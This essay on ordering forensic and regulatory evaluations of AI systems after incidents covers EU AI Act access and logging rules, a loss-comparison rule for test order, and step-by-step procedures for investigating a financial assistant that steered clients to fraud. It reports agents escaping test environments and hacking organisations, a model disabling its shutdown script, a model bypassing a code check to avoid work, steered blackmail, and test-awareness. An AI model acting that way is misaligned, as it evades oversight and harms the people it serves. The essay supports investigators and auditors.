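Article 73 restricts what companies do to their own systems. The Act separately allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, such as the one the financial assistant runs on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

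When the Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may ask for access to an API, the source code, the weights or the computers that host the model. It may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model. Its access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

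Article 2 of the regulation allows the Commission's experts to inspect a model's state, which would include passive reading, and to modify it, which would include steering and ablation. It doesn't set an order. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but Article 2 doesn't require the experts to question the model through an API or save a snapshot before they alter it. Article 73(6) wouldn't fill this gap, because it restricts providers. The gap matters most if the experts modify a live service instead of a fork.

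### Tests that the provider may not record

Under the same article, the Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider might read the questions and train its next model on them, or recognise the Commission's account and give it more careful answers than other users receive.

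But the provider's logs may also be the best record of what the examiners did. If they altered a live assistant's memory and nobody kept a record, a later investigator who found an odd entry couldn't tell whether it came from a client or a test. Missing logs would also make it harder to show which version of the model had answered, because version attestation is still at an early stage. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission treats disabling monitoring tools as a change that may require notice. The Commission's own power over logging covers only logs of its access, but using that power could create a similar gap in the evidence.

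A provider that wants to challenge the results can see the European Commission's file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, and then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can see more of the file than the provider can, but the Commission's internal documents normally stay closed. The regulation doesn't specify whether the raw record of a test session counts as an internal document. Outside experts who run tests for the Commission have to protect the sensitive information they receive and keep it available to the Commission, which is a weaker safeguard than a duty to record every prompt and alteration.

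To keep its questions secret while preserving a complete record, the Commission could keep its own log and give the provider a hash of it after each session. The hash wouldn't reveal the questions, but if the Commission later disclosed the log, the provider could check that nobody had changed it. Because a hash can't show that the log was complete to begin with, the provider could also keep a count of the Commission's requests, with times and model versions but no text. The regulation seems to allow this, because the Commission may switch off logging only as far as necessary.

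### Evidence from the summer of 2026

The Commission may soon have to rely on evidence that is already months old. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January. So far the Commission has only requested information, and it is still assessing the replies. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

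OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission sent its requests in October. Any log that a company kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then. Article 73(6) probably didn't require either company to preserve anything, because the incidents happened while they were testing models, not while a high-risk system was in use. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and testing before a model's release, though not testing in real-world conditions. The investigators may therefore depend on what the companies chose to keep, such as the transcripts that Anthropic used to re-run its incidents.

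They may also need that evidence for a long time. The implementing regulation, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the Commission five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a normal limit of ten.

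## In what order should an evaluation proceed?

No law sets the order in which the regulator and the engineers must test the financial assistant, so they have to agree on one themselves. They could start with black-box tests, with the most fragile evidence or with passive reading, or they could run everything in parallel on separate forks. Researchers have published arguments for the first two options. Nobody seems to have published a full case for either of the others, but there is a good argument for each.

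### Black-box tests first

The main argument for this order is that black-box tests require few resources and are often sufficient. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind advise their colleagues to "start simple" and move to harder methods only when simpler ones fail.

One example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. Examining the internals of such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. The team then added a statement to the prompt that shutdown took absolute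 precedence. The model complied every time, and the team ended the investigation.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends a similar method for finding out why a model did something alarming. Investigators read many transcripts to form hypotheses, then edit the prompt or the environment to test them. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a code library, but a check blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding work. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. *Model Incrimination*, which studies six simulated settings of this kind, also begins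 by generating hypotheses.

The DeepMind researchers start with black-box methods because they are quick, and their list of easy methods also includes steering and probing. None of this is a forensic argument, which would be that evaluators should question a system first to preserve it for others. No one seems to have published that argument, and it is weak as a general rule because questions can alter an assistant that has a memory.

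The argument from cost also depends on how informative the model's written reasoning is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts that investigators will need another source of hypotheses if future models reason less openly. Anthropic has already had to withdraw one explanation based on its models' written reasoning.

### The most fragile evidence first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to collect the most volatile evidence they can reach first, however useful the more durable evidence might be. Even an investigator who has the weights should start with whatever the running system still holds in memory. This might mean spending an hour on useless data, but starting with the weights might destroy the only record of what the model received.

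Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations. It also mainly covers the order in which to collect evidence. It doesn't specify whether investigators should question a fork or ablate it first once they have saved everything they can.

### Passive reading first

Asking an assistant a question may add to its memory file or push something out of it, but reading a copy of the file leaves the assistant unchanged. Reading first therefore protects the memory without affecting the later questions.

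No one has published this argument, although some work comes close. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell firms to preserve prompts, logs and document stores before these change, but don't say to read them before asking questions. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a workflow for image models in which users look at the model's prediction, identify the internal components that contributed most to it, form a hypothesis, and test that hypothesis by steering. Reading comes before intervention here, but the workflow starts with the model's output and is meant to produce good hypotheses rather than to protect evidence.

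The argument for running non-destructive tests first is strongest for stored memory and logs. An investigator has to replay saved conversations on a copy of the model before reading its activations. Reading can also narrow what an investigator asks later, as when AuditBench agents read summaries and then asked fewer questions.

### Parallel tests on forks

Separate forks keep the tests from spoiling each other's evidence. They also let the regulator and the engineers work without seeing each other's results, so that an early mistake by one team doesn't mislead the other. Each team then orders its tests by the resources they require and how much it expects to learn from them.

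The nearest published support comes from Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. They want developers to run automated black-box and white-box tests on every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and to keep cryptographically signed records of the results. They don't say which kind of test should come first. They recommend both because they are concerned about sabotage during training, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, and they think black-box tests alone would probably miss a backdoor. The case for parallel forks after an incident therefore extends their proposal.

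### What evaluators do now

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, cover a model's behaviour before its internals. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the alignment chapter for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers training, pilot use, an automated audit of behaviour and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute before the white-box analyses. *Section 4a* and *Section 4b*, which summarise the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, follow much the same order. This may not be the order in which the tests were run, and the contents list includes no reason for it.

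Anthropic also uses internal tools to decide which behaviour to examine. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the Mythos Preview summary, describes an automated system that searched transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which an internal feature was more active than in 99% of cases. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. Here, passive reading came before any close study of the behaviour.

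Anthropic combined the methods when it evaluated Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the internal evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. The behavioural audit had to come first because it produced the transcripts that the investigator analysed.

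cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. One way to find out is to intervene. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes work in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards treating a test as real use, and the model then resorted to blackmail more often. The DeepMind team couldn't think of a method likely to do better than steering here. But some of the vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, and the team notes that a vector might also carry concepts related to misbehaviour. An investigator would need to rule this out before concluding that awareness of the test had been keeping the model honest.

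Evaluators often test a different copy of a model from the one people use. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because both use the same underlying model. The inference is reasonable for the model, but it doesn't cover the whole deployed system, because Fable 5's filters send some requests to an older model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a test of online influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" variant, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. Such a test measures what the model could do for somebody who got past its refusals. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

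Outside evaluators may have little choice of order. Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 through prompts and could read its reasoning, but they couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning. The snapshot wasn't available for one comparison, so they used the released Opus 4.5, which had behaved very similarly on related measures. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that the institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders who start with black-box tests may do so only because they can't run any others.

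Anthropic explains the reason for one sequence on its Alignment Science blog. Its researchers first search simulated settings for failures. When they find a striking transcript, they ask whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. They ask because a transcript found by deliberately searching for failures provides little evidence on its own about the risk in deployment.

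### A rule for two tests

When two tests have to use the same system, investigators can compare what they would lose in each order. Call the tests A and B, and let V(A) and V(B) be the value of the evidence each would produce if it went first. Let d(A) be the share of B's value that A destroys, and d(B) the share of A's value that B destroys. Running A first loses d(A) · V(B), and running B first loses d(B) · V(A). So A should go first if

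d(A) · V(B) < d(B) · V(A)

Suppose A is a set of test enquiries to the live assistant, and B tests whether repairing the live model by fine-tuning stops the steering. Using invented numbers, say the investigators value A at 40 and B at 50. They think running A first would destroy 10% of B's value, because the enquiries would change the assistant's memory, and running B first would destroy 60% of A's value.

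| Order | Value lost | Value kept, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 85 |
| B, then A | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 66 |

The enquiries should go first, even though the fine-tuning test is worth more.

Investigators will rarely know these numbers well, but they can check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the order. In this example, the order would change only if the enquiries destroyed more than 48% of the fine-tuning test's value, since 0.48 × 50 = 24. If nobody thinks the true figure could be that high, the investigators don't need a better estimate.

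Now let B be passive reading of the assistant's memory, part of which A would overwrite. Reading a copy of the memory destroys nothing, so d(B) is zero. B should therefore go first if the memory has any value at all.

The shares should also include what is lost by waiting. If the enquiries take five weeks and the software deletes its logs after 30 days, the existing logs will lose all their value if the enquiries run first, even though no enquiry touches them. This is why evaluators usually collect fragile evidence first.

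Comparing three or more tests in pairs may not produce a consistent order, because A might belong before B, B before C, and C before A. The investigators can instead add up the losses for every possible order, and three tests have only six possible orders.

If A and B run on separate forks, neither can damage the other's evidence, so both losses are zero and only the time each test takes and the information it gives matter. Suppose that reading the saved transcripts takes two hours and has a 30% chance of revealing the cause, that an internal analysis takes 20 hours and has a 60% chance, and that neither method's success depends on the other's. These numbers are invented too. If the investigators stop as soon as they find the cause, starting with the transcripts takes 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 16 hours on average, while starting with the internal analysis takes 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 20.8 hours. In general,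 they should start with the test that has the highest chance of success per hour. In a serious case they may not want to stop at the first plausible answer, and then they might as well run both at once.

### The financial assistant: an investigator with the weights

Suppose the firm and the supplier cooperate, and one investigator has the weights, the records and the assistant's memory. A sensible procedure would be:

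1. Stop the harm with the smallest change that works, such as withdrawing the assistant's permission to execute transactions, and give any notice that Article 73(6) requires.
2. Save the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Copy open conversations, then logs, the document store and the memory, and finally the weights. Record a hash of each file.
3. Start several forks from this snapshot, with simulated tools in place of real ones, and check that they steer clients about as often as the logs show.
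4. Read the saved conversations, the model's written reasoning and a copy of the memory. Write down every plausible cause before testing any of them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes includes the possibility that nobody attacked the system and that it produced the harmful advice while working normally.
5. Change one part of the input at a time on fresh forks, for example by removing the suspect document. If a conversation is long, restart it from the middle to see whether the steering still happens, and keep halving the remaining stretch to find the turn that matters.
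6. At the same time, have other people replay the saved conversations on separate forks and read the activations.
7. Ablate or steer a fresh fork to test any internal cause that these steps suggest, and compare it with an unaltered fork.
8. Fine-tune a fork if the model may be hiding something or if the supplier wants to test a repair.

The rule for two tests determines only the early steps in this list. Saving comes first because later steps could destroy evidence that nobody has copied. From step 4 onwards, the order reflects effort. Reading takes little effort, changing an input takes nearly as little, and fine-tuning takes more computing time and makes the result harder to interpret. An investigator with good reason to suspect poisoned training data could start with the internal tests without losing evidence.

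For step 5, the investigator could use Karvonen and colleagues' design. They fixed a single yes-or-no question that anyone could answer from one response. They generated 30 responses to each prompt and another 30 after each edit to it, then compared how often the answer was yes. For the assistant, the question might be whether the reply recommends the fraudulent product. At the usual significance level and power, 30 runs in each condition are roughly enough to detect a fall from 30% to 3%. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% requires about 290 in each.

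### The financial assistant: an investigator with only an API

The regulator's team can't make a fork, so every question may alter the only system it can reach. Its order matters much more:

1. Before sending any questions, ask the firm and the supplier to preserve the records, the memory and the exact version of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise making such requests early, because a later update may make the behaviour impossible to reproduce.
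2. Save the transcripts it already has, with times and version names.
3. Find out whether the assistant remembers. The team can mention an unusual fact in one test account, open a new conversation in the same account and ask about it. It should then stop using that account. If the assistant doesn't recall the fact, it may still have stored something else.
4. Send the original client enquiries, unchanged, from new accounts.
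5. Send variations on those enquiries, also from new accounts.
6. Ask direct questions last, such as why the assistant recommends the product or whether it thinks this is a test.
7. Repeat some of the original enquiries from unused accounts. If the answers have changed, the tests or an update may have changed the system.

The rule supports putting direct questions after the original enquiries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the enquiries are worth 50 and the direct questions 20. Running the enquiries first would destroy 10% of the value of the direct questions, a loss of 2. Running the direct questions first would destroy 40% of the value of the enquiries, a loss of 20, because the assistant might become more careful about the product.

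The team can also ask the supplier to run internal tests. If the supplier agrees, the team should specify in writing which tests to run and on which copy before it sees any results, so that neither side can choose the most convenient ones afterwards.

### A log of every test

Both investigators should record every test, including the ones that failed or that someone abandoned. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be traceable and, where feasible, reproducible, which is impossible if the auditors remember only the tests that worked. In Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, the AI agent that runs the experiments writes one line for each, describing the edit and giving the rates before and after it. An investigator of the financial assistant would also need to record the copy and what the test left behind. These entries are invented:

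| Test | Copy | Action | Recommended the product | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 forks of the snapshot | Replayed a client's enquiry | 9 of 30 | New notes in memory; forks deleted |
| 2 | 30 new forks | Removed the suspect document, then replayed the enquiry | 8 of 30 | Document store and memory; forks deleted |
| 3 | 30 new forks | Ablated one direction while the model ran, then replayed the enquiry | 1 of 30 | New notes in memory; weights unchanged; forks deleted |
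| 4 | Live assistant, new account | Sent the same enquiry | 1 of 1 | Two new notes, still in memory |

The full log should include the time, the tester's name, the exact text of each input, the software settings and the model version. It should also include which earlier results the tester had seen, so that anyone reviewing the conclusions later can take this into account. For example, a tester who knows the result of test 3 may look for an internal cause and pay less attention to the document store.

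### Objections

The engineers may object that an evaluator who has less than a week with a model can't spend most of it saving files. But forks can save time. If questioning takes four days and internal tests take three, doing both at once takes four days instead of seven. The steps that can't wait are mostly copying, and software can do much of that automatically if the firm has prepared for an incident. A firm that hasn't prepared may need days to find its records.

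Cost is a stronger objection. Each fork of a large model needs expensive hardware, and somebody has to build the simulated tools. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that such investigations take so much labour that many false alarms would make them unworkable. The full procedure therefore makes sense only for serious incidents. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do algebra, and the system keeps nothing between conversations, they can simply ask the model.

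The regulator might add that a fork isn't the system that misled the clients. The original assistant dealt with real people and outside services, which a snapshot can't include. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that language models could simulate the missing responses, but the tested model may notice. Souly and colleagues tested this by asking models to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models found the simulated opportunities for sabotage more test-like than real use. So fraudulent advice from a fork is good evidence against the assistant, but sound advice is weaker evidence in its favour. Once the investigators have a complete snapshot, they can risk a few tests on the live assistant, since those tests can no longer destroy the only copy of its memory.

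The last objection is that an investigator who begins with questions may ask the wrong ones. *From Attribution to Action* describes a medical image model that misclassified an image after someone overlaid the word "regular" on it. The component that contributed most to the error responds to text. An investigator who had tested the model only with different medical images might never have thought to add words. After the internal finding, the obvious next step is a black-box test that removes the word and runs the image again.

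The rule can include this benefit if d can be negative. Suppose B is an internal test on a fork, and its findings would make the questions in A 20% more valuable. Then d(B) is −0.2, and with V(A) at 40, running B first gains 8. The investigators would have to guess d(B), because nobody appears to have measured it.

With forks, the investigators don't have to predict the benefit. They can ask their questions, look inside the model, and then ask better questions on a fresh fork. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to follow a standard process but be free to change its scope as issues emerge. The regulator's team can't start again, so it should keep some accounts and some of the original enquiries unused until the supplier's engineers have reported their findings.
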